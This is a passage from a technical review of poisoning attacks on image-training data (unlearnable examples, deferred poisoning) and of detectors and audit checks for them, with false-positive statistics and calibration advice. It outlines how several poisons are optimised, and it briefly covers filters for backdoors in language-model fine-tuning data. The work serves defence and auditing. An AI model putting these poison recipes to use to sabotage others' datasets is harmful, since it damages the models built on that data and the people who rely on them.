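The first term is small when the classifier can predict the label from the noise alone. The second is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability for the altered image x − δ, as u does. With λ at 0.9 and the usual budget of 8/255, making the noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 41 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 15 hours for its robust variant. A ResNet-18 trained on the result scores 12.77% on clean test images. Accuracy stays at 90.71% when the researchers use only the second term, so the first causes nearly all of the drop.

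Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this poison can be detected. A linear model seems likely to catch it, since they explicitly aimed for linear separability. When they moved the noise onto other images, a trained network gave the noise's label 96.60% of the time. But detection still needs testing, because a linear model can fit the noise perfectly and still struggle with the finished images, as it does with robust error-minimising noise. The second term above also makes the finished images less informative to a linear classifier, at least to the one that produced the noise.

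*When Priors Backfire* (ICLR 2026) questions an assumption that the detectors share with most of the poisons, that the recipient trains a network from random starting values. In practice, many people take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and adjust it to their own data. When the researchers did this with poisoned datasets, older poisons often lost much of their effect. A pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it can connect the labels to the picture instead of the noise. As the researchers replaced its layers one by one with untrained ones, the poison became effective again.

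The next table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with the two-layer readings from Zhu and colleagues. The two groups may have used different versions of each poison.

| CIFAR-10 version | Two-layer reading | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.33% | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising | 99.77% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 99.41% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 78.85% | 82.72% |
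| New poison from *When Priors Backfire* | untested | 14.40% |

The two-layer test and both brightness shifts flag transferable unlearnable examples, yet these examples lower a pretrained network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Someone with a pretrained network could therefore reject a usable dataset. The effect also varies between networks. With a pretrained ResNet-50, accuracy was 86.48% for clean data, 85.06% with robust error-minimising noise, and 57.54% with error-minimising noise.

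The last row is a poison that the researchers designed to overcome pretraining. Their procedure alternates between two steps. It first trains a pretrained network on correctly labeled images that carry their own class's noise. It then adjusts each class's noise so that the network assigns images from other classes to that class when the noise is added to them. For example, the network should classify a frog with the truck noise as a truck. The noise has to override what the network has already learned about frogs. On CIFAR-10, the poison reduces the accuracy of all four pretrained networks they tried to 22.14% or less.

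Their experiments cover several datasets and networks, training from scratch, and visualisations, but not detection, so the detectability of this poison is also untested. They describe the noise as class-wise, which is usually the easiest kind to find, so it would be surprising if the two-layer network missed it completely. A more worrying poison would harm only pretrained networks and leave little for a small untrained one to learn. The whole-dataset tests could miss such a poison because none of them starts from a pretrained network.

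*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, from May, combines ordinary pixel noise within 8/255 with a small colour shift that applies the same red, green and blue offsets to every image of a class. Both parts push the image's features towards a different class, and the researchers optimise them against five snapshots of a network at once. A treatment that removes only the fine noise or only the colour should leave the other part in place.

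The researchers tested this poison against many treatments but didn't run any detector. With the defence that Zhu and colleagues published alongside their detection tests, a ResNet-18 reached 83.55% accuracy on error-minimising noise but only 11.49% on the dual-branch poison. The best result among the seven main treatments was 57.49%, far below what clean data gives. With older poisons, a recipient who doubted a dataset could often treat it as a precaution and lose a few points of accuracy. Treatment works poorly against this poison, so recognising it in advance matters more. The researchers recommend dataset integrity checks and robust detection as safeguards against misuse.

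It's hard to predict how the existing tests would do. A small network could detect the poison from its pixel noise. The colour shift is less familiar, because it adds a constant to every pixel, as the brightness test does to all the images at once. The test would leave the differences between classes unchanged, but a network trained at one brightness might not recognise them at another. The colour shift alone still cuts a ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.70%, so a detector that removed or ignored the pixel noise would leave a working poison behind.

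### A poison that leaves accuracy almost intact

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, describe an attack that would also pass the usual checks on a finished model. They argue that ordinary availability poisons are less dangerous than people think, because the victim eventually notices the model's poor performance on validation data. Their poison makes the model fragile but leaves its accuracy on clean images nearly normal, at least on some datasets.

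The attack works on curvature. A model's loss changes as its input changes, and for a robust model the loss stays low in a wide region around each image. The poison aims for a network whose loss is just as low at the image itself but rises steeply on all sides, so that a tiny change to the input can cause an error. To measure steepness, He and colleagues use the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. They choose noise that lowers

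$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H)$$

where the second term is the sum of the squared entries of H. A perturbation budget of 3/255 is enough. The table compares networks trained on clean and poisoned data. Robustness here is the average size of the smallest change that makes the network err under an attack called DeepFool, as a percentage of the size of the image, so lower values mean a more fragile model.

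| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Robustness, clean | Robustness, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% | 73% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |

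He et al. say that the accuracies are almost the same, which is true only of TinyImageNet. A loss of 14 points on CIFAR-10 would alert anyone who knew what a VGG16 should score there. On TinyImageNet, testing on even a perfect set of clean images would reveal nothing, although an attacker needs a change only a third as large to cause an error.

The fragility also shows up without an attacker. With random Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 test images, the clean VGG16 scored 80% and the poisoned one 45%. A recipient could run the same check on a finished model, but would struggle to interpret the result without a comparison model trained on clean data, because clean networks differ a lot. A clean ResNet-18 scored only 60% with the same noise.

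These are not unlearnable examples by Zhu and colleagues' definition, because accuracy on clean data stays high. The whole-dataset tests therefore weren't built to catch them, and He and colleagues didn't run any detector. The tests might still detect them, because the first term in the formula above also defines error-minimising noise, and lowering it tends to make labels easier to predict. If the noise contains a pattern that makes labels easy to predict, a small network could find it, but this would need testing.

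Partial poisoning weakens the attack but doesn't always stop it. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the VGG16 was about as robust as the one trained on clean data. With 60% poisoned, robustness under DeepFool fell from 1.19% to 0.65%, but accuracy was still 86%, only three points below clean training. That combination is arguably harder to notice than full poisoning, and it resembles the fragility that Liu and colleagues found with ordinary unlearnable examples.

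### Data other than images

All the unlearnable-example detectors described here work on labelled images. Poisons also exist for text, audio and 3D point clouds, and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* cites work on video for object tracking and on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. A limited search found no published detector for unlearnable text, audio, video or 3D data.

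Some of the image tests would be easy to adapt, and others would fail for basic reasons:

- **Text.** A linear model that only counts words often sorts clean documents by topic with well over 70% accuracy. A test that treats an easy fit as a sign of poison would flag many ordinary text datasets unless someone found a new bound.
- **Audio.** Engineers often turn sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. The image tests would run on spectrograms without modification, but their bounds come from photographs and may not suit them.
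- **Video.** The two-layer test, already impractical for large photographs, would need almost six trillion weights for a clip of 16 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels. In object tracking there is also no single class label for the network to predict.
- **3D point clouds.** A point cloud is a list of positions in no particular order, so a linear model with one weight for each place in the list has nothing stable to fit. A detector would need a network that ignores the order.

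Iterative Filtering should be the easiest detector to apply to other classification tasks, because it requires only labels and a network that can learn them. But its results on images give little reason to assume that networks also learn poisoned text or sound sooner than clean data.

Image collections with captions instead of class labels raise a similar difficulty. Tests that measure how easily a network predicts a class label can't run on them without changes, because a caption isn't one of a fixed list of answers. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* includes a small experiment on matching photographs to captions, in which the correct caption appeared among the top ten results for 13.9% of photographs with the poison, down from 22.7% without it.

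## How often clean datasets would be flagged

Most experiments so far measure how much poison a detector misses. Much less evidence exists on how often detectors flag clean datasets. An auditor needs to know both rates, because every false alarm wastes the recipient's time and may cast suspicion on an honest supplier.

### Three clean datasets

The main published count of flagged clean datasets comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran their whole-dataset tests on clean and poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Each cell in the table shows how many of the three clean datasets a test flags at that detection bound, followed by how many of the 30 poisoned datasets it misses.

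| Detection bound | Linear | Two-layer | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 20% | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 30% | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 40% | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 50% | 0 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 60% | 0 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 70% | 0 / 6 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

No clean dataset is flagged at a bound of 60% or higher. The highest clean reading is 57.33%, for the two-layer network on CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below the recommended bound of 70%. Two clean readings are less than one point below the 50% bound, so a second training run could turn either into a false alarm.

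Three datasets are too few to say much about the false positive rate. If a test flags clean datasets at a rate p, it passes n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 3, the limit is 63%. This is the highest false-positive rate still compatible with three correct verdicts, not an estimate of how often the tests are wrong. A test that flags 10% of clean datasets would correctly clear all three 73% of the time, and one that flags half of them would do so 12.5% of the time.

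To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 5%, an auditor needs to test 59 clean datasets without a false alarm. For a rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299. If there is one false alarm, the 5% claim requires 93 datasets instead of 59.

Running four versions of the tests doesn't add to the evidence, because all four ran on the same three datasets. The calculation also assumes that the three are a random sample of the datasets a recipient might get, but they are standard benchmarks of small, varied colour photographs, with the same number of images in every class. Even the 63% limit therefore applies only to datasets of that kind.

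### Clean datasets that are easy to fit

A 70% bound would almost certainly flag two widely used image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), both made up of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, trained dozens of simple classifiers on both. A linear support vector machine reached 83.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 92.9% on MNIST, and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units reached 87.1% and about 97%, respectively. A paper on optical computing, *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (2025), reports similar accuracies for a linear classifier, 85.17% on Fashion-MNIST and 92.03% on MNIST.

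These are accuracies on test images, but the detector measures accuracy on training images. A classifier usually does at least as well on images it has trained on, so the detector should measure at least these accuracies unless the auditor uses strong augmentation or trains the model badly. Bad training is a real possibility. In Xiao and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST results, one type of linear classifier scores anywhere from 48.4% to 83.6% depending on its settings, so one auditor could flag the dataset and another pass it.

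Memorisation makes small clean datasets linearly separable, but it doesn't explain these results. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, or about 77 images per dimension, compared with 16 for CIFAR-10. The accuracies were also measured on unseen images, so using held-out accuracy instead of training accuracy wouldn't prevent the false alarm.

The pictures are easy to classify because of how Xiao and colleagues prepared them. They took front-view photographs from an online shop, trimmed the plain background, scaled each item to the same length and centred it. A given pixel therefore tends to show the same part of a garment, such as a sleeve or the gap between two trouser legs, so a weighted sum of pixels can help tell garments apart. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, a frog can be anywhere in the picture and face any direction.

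Product catalogues, passport photographs, scanned forms and pictures of parts on a production line are similarly uniform. A company is at least as likely to buy data like these as a collection of miscellaneous small photographs, so false alarms could be common in practice even if they never occur on CIFAR-10. If the bound were raised to 90%, Fashion-MNIST might no longer be flagged, but MNIST probably still would be, and the two-layer test would miss nine of the 30 poisoned datasets.

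Unequal classes can cause a false alarm even if the network learns nothing from the pictures. If 85% of the X-rays in a dataset show healthy lungs, a network that labels every image "healthy" has a training accuracy of 85%. The experiments on the three benchmarks couldn't have revealed this problem. An auditor can avoid it by calculating accuracy for each class and averaging the results. A network that gives every image the same label then scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. Even then, a 70% bound is hard to justify for two classes, since it is only 20 points above guessing.

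### Natural shortcuts

Natural shortcuts, such as the grass behind cows in photos, can also cause an audit to flag a clean dataset. X-rays are the standard example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to study how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Hospitals differ in their machines, image processing and the markers they put on the images. If one hospital contributes most of the pneumonia cases, a network can predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising that hospital's images.

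Sometimes the style of the images in a dataset varies with the label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, criticises earlier work on detecting COVID-19 because most of the published papers took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from one public collection of children aged one to five from Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could score well by telling children from adults. According to the study, such differences may have inflated the reported accuracy.

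A model trained on a clean dataset can show the same symptoms as one trained on an unlearnable dataset, performing well on data from the same source and poorly on other data. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, researchers often test X-ray algorithms only on images from the same source as the training data, and so overlook poor performance elsewhere. Researchers can miss poisoning in the same way if they validate only on a split of the poisoned dataset.

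An alarm about such a dataset is a false positive if the recipient wants to know whether someone tampered with the images, but correct if they want to know whether a model trained on them will work on other people's X-rays. An alarm about MNIST is wrong in both cases, because a model trained on MNIST reads other digits in the same format very well.

The tests can't distinguish these cases, because a high reading means only that the labels are unusually easy to predict. An auditor should report just that, and look for the cause before alleging poison. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the labels are easy to predict because healthy and diseased X-rays came from different hospitals, the remedy is to collect both kinds from the same hospitals, which wouldn't help if someone had added noise to the images.

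A low reading is also not evidence that a dataset is free of natural shortcuts. A small marker whose position varies from image to image may be easy for a deep network to use but hard for a two-layer one. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on deliberate perturbations of three general-purpose benchmarks, so it is unknown how often their tests would catch an accidental shortcut in medical images.

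### Filters run on clean data alone

A direct way to measure a per-sample filter's false positives is to run it on a clean dataset and count the samples it removes. The published tests of Iterative Filtering don't do this, since their lowest poison ratio is 20%.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a filter in *GradSentry* that screens language-model fine-tuning data for backdoors. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new data. They compared the filter with two earlier backdoor filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, on four clean question-and-answer datasets. The table gives the share of samples that each filter kept.

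| Filter | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 79.45% | 66.16% | 56.76% | 91.16% | 73.38% |
| GraCeFul | 52.46% | 95.70% | 77.64% | 91.66% | 79.37% |
| GradSentry | 89.36% | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.42% | 97.17% |

GraCeFul flagged 47.5% of WebQA's training examples when none were poisoned, so it would have discarded about 1,600 of the 3,401 for no benefit. You couldn't predict this from its results on poisoned data. When 10% of WebQA was poisoned, its recall was between 88.5% and 89.7%, depending on the attack. The paper also reports its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the two figures together imply a precision of 100%, meaning that the filter flagged essentially no clean examples.

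Zhao and colleagues attribute the false positives of CUBE and GraCeFul on clean data to clustering. Both filters sort the samples into groups and look for an abnormal one. Poisoned samples can form that group, but if there are none, the filter may split the clean data and discard part of it. GradSentry scores each sample separately and looks for a gap between two peaks in the scores. If it doesn't find two peaks, it uses a fixed threshold. Its false positive rate on WebQA was 10.6% without poison and about 9% with 10% poison, the second figure being calculated from its published recall and F1 scores.

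A false positive rate measured on partly poisoned data may therefore be useless as a guide to the rate on clean data. According to the recalculated error rates, Iterative Filtering flagged at most about 3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images at a 20% poison ratio. But the method flags every image that still has its original label at the end. On a clean dataset, those would be the images that its networks consistently classify correctly, which could be a large share of an easy dataset.

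Mixing sources can also raise the false positive rate. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for images with captions. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. When all the data was clean, it removed 5% to 10% of each of three collections, but 20% of a mixture of four. The false positives were distributed very unevenly within the mixture.

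| Source within the clean mixture | Share removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.42% |
| CIRR | 25.77% |
| COCO, training images | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation images | 5.73% |

The filter removed only 5.00% of CC3M when run on that dataset alone. The same examples can get different results because the filter evaluates each one relative to the rest of the data, and examples that are normal for CC3M evidently stand out in the combined data. A recipient who merges several deliveries before the audit could get many more false alarms than one who checks each delivery separately.

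These rates don't carry over directly to unlearnable images, because the filters detect other attacks in other kinds of data. But they show that a published filter can perform very well on poisoned datasets and still seriously damage a clean one.

### What an alarm means when poison is rare

If poisoned datasets are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 datasets are poisoned and a test catches 97 of them, which is close to the two-layer network's detection rate at a 70% bound (29 out of 30). If the test also flags 10% of the 9,900 clean datasets, it raises 990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its 1,087 alarms are correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 99 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are correct.

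For a share π of poisoned datasets, a detection rate s and a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The next table keeps s at 97%. Its first column of results uses 63%, the upper limit from the three clean benchmarks.

| Datasets that are poisoned | 63% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
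| 10% | 15% | 52% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

If 1% of datasets are poisoned, the false positive rate has to be below about 1% for most alarms to be true. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean datasets, a hundred times as many as Zhu and colleagues tested.

A test with many false alarms can still be worth running if each alarm costs little to investigate. When 9% of alarms are true, the recipient investigates about eleven datasets for each poisoned one found. This is worthwhile if an investigation costs less than about an eleventh of what the recipient would lose by training on a poisoned dataset. Passes are more informative than alarms in this example. Only three of the 8,913 datasets that pass (0.03%) are poisoned, compared with 1% of all the datasets tested. But this result depends on the 97% detection rate, which comes from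 known poisons covering every image.

Running a second test on the flagged datasets will probably clear fewer of the clean ones than it would if the two tests' errors were independent. If each test independently flagged 10% of clean datasets, only 1% would fail both, but a clean dataset with labels that are very easy to learn could fail both for the same reason. A follow-up test that relies on different evidence is more useful than another measure of how easily a network learns the labels.

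The 1% in the example is an assumption. Zhu and colleagues poisoned their datasets themselves, so their results don't show how common unlearnable poisoning is in datasets that people exchange. The rate probably varies a lot by source. People who protect their own photographs would leave some poisoned images in a scraped collection, while a saboteur might poison every image in a dataset they deliver. The 97% detection rate applies only when the entire dataset is poisoned.

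Surveying public datasets with one of the existing tests wouldn't settle the matter unless the false positive rate were known. If the test flags a share a of all datasets, then

$$\pi = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the test flags 5% of the datasets in the survey and catches 97% of poisoned ones. The share that are poisoned is then 5.2% if the test never flags clean datasets, 3.2% if it flags 2% of them, and zero if it flags 5%. The results on the three clean benchmarks don't rule out any of these false positive rates, so the survey couldn't show whether 5.2% of the datasets were poisoned or none were.

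### Setting the bound from comparable data

A bound of 70% works for CIFAR-10 because clean CIFAR-10 scores well below it. For other data, an auditor can find a suitable bound by experiment:

1. Collect clean datasets that resemble the suspect one in subject, image size, number of images, number of classes and class balance.
2. Run the test on each of them with the same network, augmentation and number of training passes.
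3. Set the bound at the highest clean reading.
4. Add several known poisons to the same datasets, run the test again and check that the readings are above the bound.

If the suspect dataset is clean and comparable to the n clean datasets, its reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. The probability that it ranks highest, causing a false alarm in step 3, is therefore 1/(n + 1). That is 25% for three clean datasets, 5% for 19 and 1% for 99.

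These figures are averages, and an unlucky choice of 19 datasets could give a bound with a much higher false positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the auditor again needs 59 clean datasets, or 299 for a rate below 1%, because the earlier formula also applies when the bound is the highest clean reading. Few people have that many. Cutting one large dataset into 59 pieces doesn't solve the problem, because pieces from the same source don't reflect how much readings vary between sources. Smaller pieces are also easier to memorise, which would push the bound up.

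Lowering the bound to fit the data can make the test more sensitive. For example, when poison covers 40% of CIFAR-10, the −0.5 shift catches only two of five poisons at a bound of 70%. All five readings are above 60%, so a bound of 55% would catch them all. But that bound is only six points above a single clean reading, and the auditor would have to repeat the clean run several times to find out whether that margin is enough.

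How often an audit flags clean data depends heavily on the calibration data. *TraceGuard*'s false positive rate on CC3M rose from 5% to 41% when the surrounding data changed, so a bound from single-source datasets may not hold for a mixed one. *SAGE* (2026), a filter that compares suspect images with verified clean ones, removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified examples were spread evenly over the classes. It removed about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn regardless of class, even where it caught less of the poison.

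A bound is also specific to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold for their filter was about 0.70 with some language models and often around 0.80 with others, on the same dataset. They conclude that no fixed value suits every model.

The ideal comparison is the same dataset before anyone altered it. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* measures how unlearnable a dataset is by counting the network parameters that are still learning, with a cut-off taken from a model trained on the original images. That works for someone developing a poison, but the recipient of a suspect dataset doesn't have the original. Any data the recipient substitutes for it must also be clean, because poisoned calibration data would raise the bound and let similar poison through.

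In step 4, the auditor may find that no bound works. On MNIST, a linear model classifies about 92% of clean digits correctly, so poison can raise the reading by at most about eight points. Ordinary variation between clean digit collections could easily be that large. An auditor with data like these would need a test that doesn't depend on how easy the labels are to predict.

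## Checks that use trusted data or human inspectors

In the most direct check, the recipient trains a model on the suspect data and scores it on a trusted test set, a small set of labelled data from an independent source that the recipient knows to be clean. This check doesn't depend on how easy the labels are to predict, so clean MNIST would pass even though a linear test would flag it. An unlearnable dataset should fail whatever kind of noise it carries, because the noise is designed to ruin accuracy on clean images. A validation split of the suspect data can't replace the trusted set, because it contains the same noise as the training images.

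The check requires a training run, which uses computation that an audit should avoid. Its result applies only to the network and training recipe that the auditor used.

### The result depends on the model

Zhu and colleagues trained five networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on clean test images. Four are convolutional networks, and the fifth, ViT, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows the final accuracy after 100 passes through the data with a starting learning rate of 0.1. The last column shows the highest accuracy that ResNet-18 reached at any point in runs with four starting learning rates, from 0.1 down to 0.0001.

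| Poison | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | ViT | ResNet-18, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class-wise | 10.32% | 11.02% | 9.95% | 80.63% | 55.71% | 79.30% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 9.43% | 10.09% | 10.10% | 10.05% | 10.35% | 40.80% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 10.00% | 10.01% | 10.31% | 11.61% | 26.22% | 49.03% |
| Error-maximising | 8.21% | 7.19% | 8.39% | 39.77% | 64.15% | 62.03% |
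| Autoregressive | 14.29% | 17.18% | 16.51% | 82.51% | 45.97% | 65.70% |
| Robust error-minimising | 24.25% | 25.30% | 21.56% | 27.94% | 19.17% | 41.53% |

The check works very well when the model is vulnerable to the poison. VGG16, ResNet-18 and the wide ResNet end at about 25% accuracy or less on every poison in the table, far below a normal result on CIFAR-10. But an auditor who tried only DenseNet-121 would see more than 80% for random class-wise and autoregressive noise. That could pass for a decent score on an unfamiliar dataset, even though a ResNet-18 trained on the same data would be nearly useless.

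No network in the table is a safe choice for every poison, and a network that resists a poison on one dataset may not resist it on another. Random class-wise noise ruins both ResNet-18 and the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reaches 53.59% with this kind of noise, while the wide ResNet reaches 2.42%. ViT's peak score is no higher than 67.30% on any of the nine poisons the researchers tried with it. The ViT scores are hard to interpret without a score on clean data for comparison, because vision transformers usually do poorly when trained from scratch on few images.

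The training method can also change the result of the check. When models were adversarially trained on data with sample-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy was 18.64% with an adversarial budget of 3/255 and 69.92% with 4/255. Starting from a pretrained network also changes the result, as described earlier. An auditor should therefore run the check with the model and training recipe the recipient intends to use. If several teams will train different models on the data, passing the check once isn't enough for all of them.

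The peak scores show that a ResNet-18 can learn a good deal from some poisoned datasets before its accuracy falls. On data poisoned with random class-wise noise, lower learning rates and early stopping raise its accuracy from 11.02% to 79.30%. Someone who keeps the best version of the model, as many engineers do, could mistake a poisoned dataset for a mediocre one. Finding that version requires clean test images, because accuracy on a poisoned validation split doesn't show when to stop. The peak is also slightly inflated, since the researchers picked it using the same images they scored it on. An auditor who wants to salvage a model this way should choose the stopping point with one half of the trusted set and measure accuracy with the other.

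### Warning signs in the learning curves

Scoring the model on the trusted set after each pass adds little computation to training and may reveal the poison long before the run ends. On clean CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy rise together. On poisoned versions, Zhu and colleagues found that training accuracy quickly reached 100% at starting learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Test accuracy either stayed low or rose slightly and soon fell back to a very low level. They conclude that the network learns something useful from the images but quickly forgets it.

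Other faults can produce part of this pattern. A network trained on many wrong labels may improve on clean images at first, then get worse as it starts to memorise the mistakes. But memorising takes time, so its training accuracy should climb slowly. If the trusted images come from a different source, accuracy on them is more likely to level off below the training accuracy than to collapse. Very fast training combined with a collapse on trusted images is therefore more suspicious than either sign alone.

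The published curves are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cover both forms of error-minimising noise and a patchwork noise. The researchers didn't set a threshold or count errors, so an auditor can use the curves as a reason to stop and investigate, but not as a test with a known false positive rate.

### How many trusted images the check needs

A few dozen trusted images are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy. Suppose a model would score 90% after training on clean data but scores 10% after training on poisoned data. On 30 trusted images, three from each of ten classes, the clean model would get about 27 right and the poisoned one about three. If the auditor flags any model that gets 15 or fewer right, the chance of flagging the clean model is less than one in ten million.

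Smaller falls need many more images. Let p₀ be the accuracy that clean training would give and p₁ the accuracy after poisoning. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging a clean dataset and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If p₀ is known exactly, the standard approximation for the number of images is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

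The constants 1.645 (for the 5%) and 0.842 (for the 80%) come from the normal distribution. The next table uses a clean accuracy of 92%.

| Accuracy after poisoning | Trusted images needed |
|---|---|
| 82% | about 60 |
| 87.5% | about 260 |
| 90% | about 1,220 |
| 91% | about 4,720 |

With 260 images, the auditor would flag any score below about 89.2%, but would still miss one in five datasets that lower the accuracy to 87.5%.

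Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes roughly four times as many images, so the check is poor at detecting poison that barely affects accuracy. That includes most partial poisoning, which, as described earlier, usually leaves accuracy close to what the clean images alone would give.

If the poison covers only a few classes, the auditor needs to measure accuracy for each class separately. Ten trusted images per class are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 10%. If the auditor flags every class with five or fewer correct answers, a clean class has about a 0.16% chance of being flagged. In the face-recognition example with 10,575 identities, that would mean about 17 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to three would reduce the expected number to about 0.1 and still catch almost 99% of the poisoned identities. However, ten images of each person add up to more than 100,000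 trusted photographs, which hardly anyone would have.

### Telling poison from a change of source

The formula assumes that the auditor knows what score a model trained on clean data would get on these trusted images. But the trusted set often comes from a different source than the suspect data, and that difference alone can lower the score, as it can when X-rays come from different hospitals. Collecting more trusted images doesn't help, because it only makes the auditor more certain that the score is low.

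To separate the two causes, the auditor can train a comparison model on clean data that resemble the suspect data, with the same classes and about as many images. The auditor uses the same network and training procedure for both models, then scores both on the trusted set. Suppose the comparison model scores 92% on its own held-out images and 84% on the trusted ones. If the suspect model scores 83% on the trusted images, the change of source explains nearly all of the shortfall. If it scores 12%, most of the shortfall has another cause.

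The comparison is more reliable when the two training sets match closely. Clean data from a third source may resemble the trusted set more or less closely than the suspect data do. If an earlier delivery from the same supplier has already produced a working model, it would be a better match than a public dataset.

Comparing two measured scores can require more images than comparing one score with a known value. To distinguish 92% from 87.5%, the auditor would need about 560 trusted images if the two models made their mistakes independently. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult images, so fewer are needed. For example, if the clean model alone is right on 6.5% of the images and the suspect model alone is right on 2%, about 260 images are enough. Accuracy also varies between training runs of the same model, so the auditor would have to train each model several times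 to detect a drop of one or two percentage points.

The auditor can get further evidence by reversing the test, training or fine-tuning a model on trusted data and scoring it on the suspect images. Networks trained on clean data mostly ignore error-minimising noise, as Wu and colleagues' experiment with transplanted noise showed. A clean model should therefore do well on the suspect images if someone has only added such noise, but badly if the images come from a very different source or have wrong labels. This reasoning does not apply to error-maximising noise, which the poisoner designs to fool a trained network.

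### When the trusted set contains poison

The trusted-set check still works with a little contamination. Suppose a poisoned model scores 10% on clean images and 100% on images that carry the poisoning noise. If 1% of the trusted images carry that noise, the model's score on the trusted set rises to only 10.9%. At 20% contamination, it rises to 28%.

Defences that learn from a supposedly clean reference set can be much more fragile. In *META-SIFT* (2022; USENIX Security Symposium 2023), Zeng, Pan and colleagues tested five of them with a few poisoned items in the reference set.

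| Defence and task | Poison in reference set | Measure | Clean reference | Contaminated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Area under ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
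| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The abstract attributes the failures to less than 1% poison, and *SAGE* repeats this claim for all five defences. The table supports it only for I-BAU, which failed at 0.8%. Two others failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%, and MW-Net at 20%. Even so, a single poisoned image made the frequency detector miss almost everything. The experiments show that an impure reference set can be dangerous, but they concern backdoors and wrong labels, so they do not show how a detector for unlearnable examples would respond.

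### What human inspectors catch

A recipient without independent data might hope to build a trusted set by inspecting the suspect images and keeping those that seem clean. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 poisoned datasets, one for each attack, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each, 10% of them poisoned. A different group of three annotators inspected each dataset. The annotators saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

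| Type of attack | Attacks tested | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Altered images with wrong labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 5 | over 86% |

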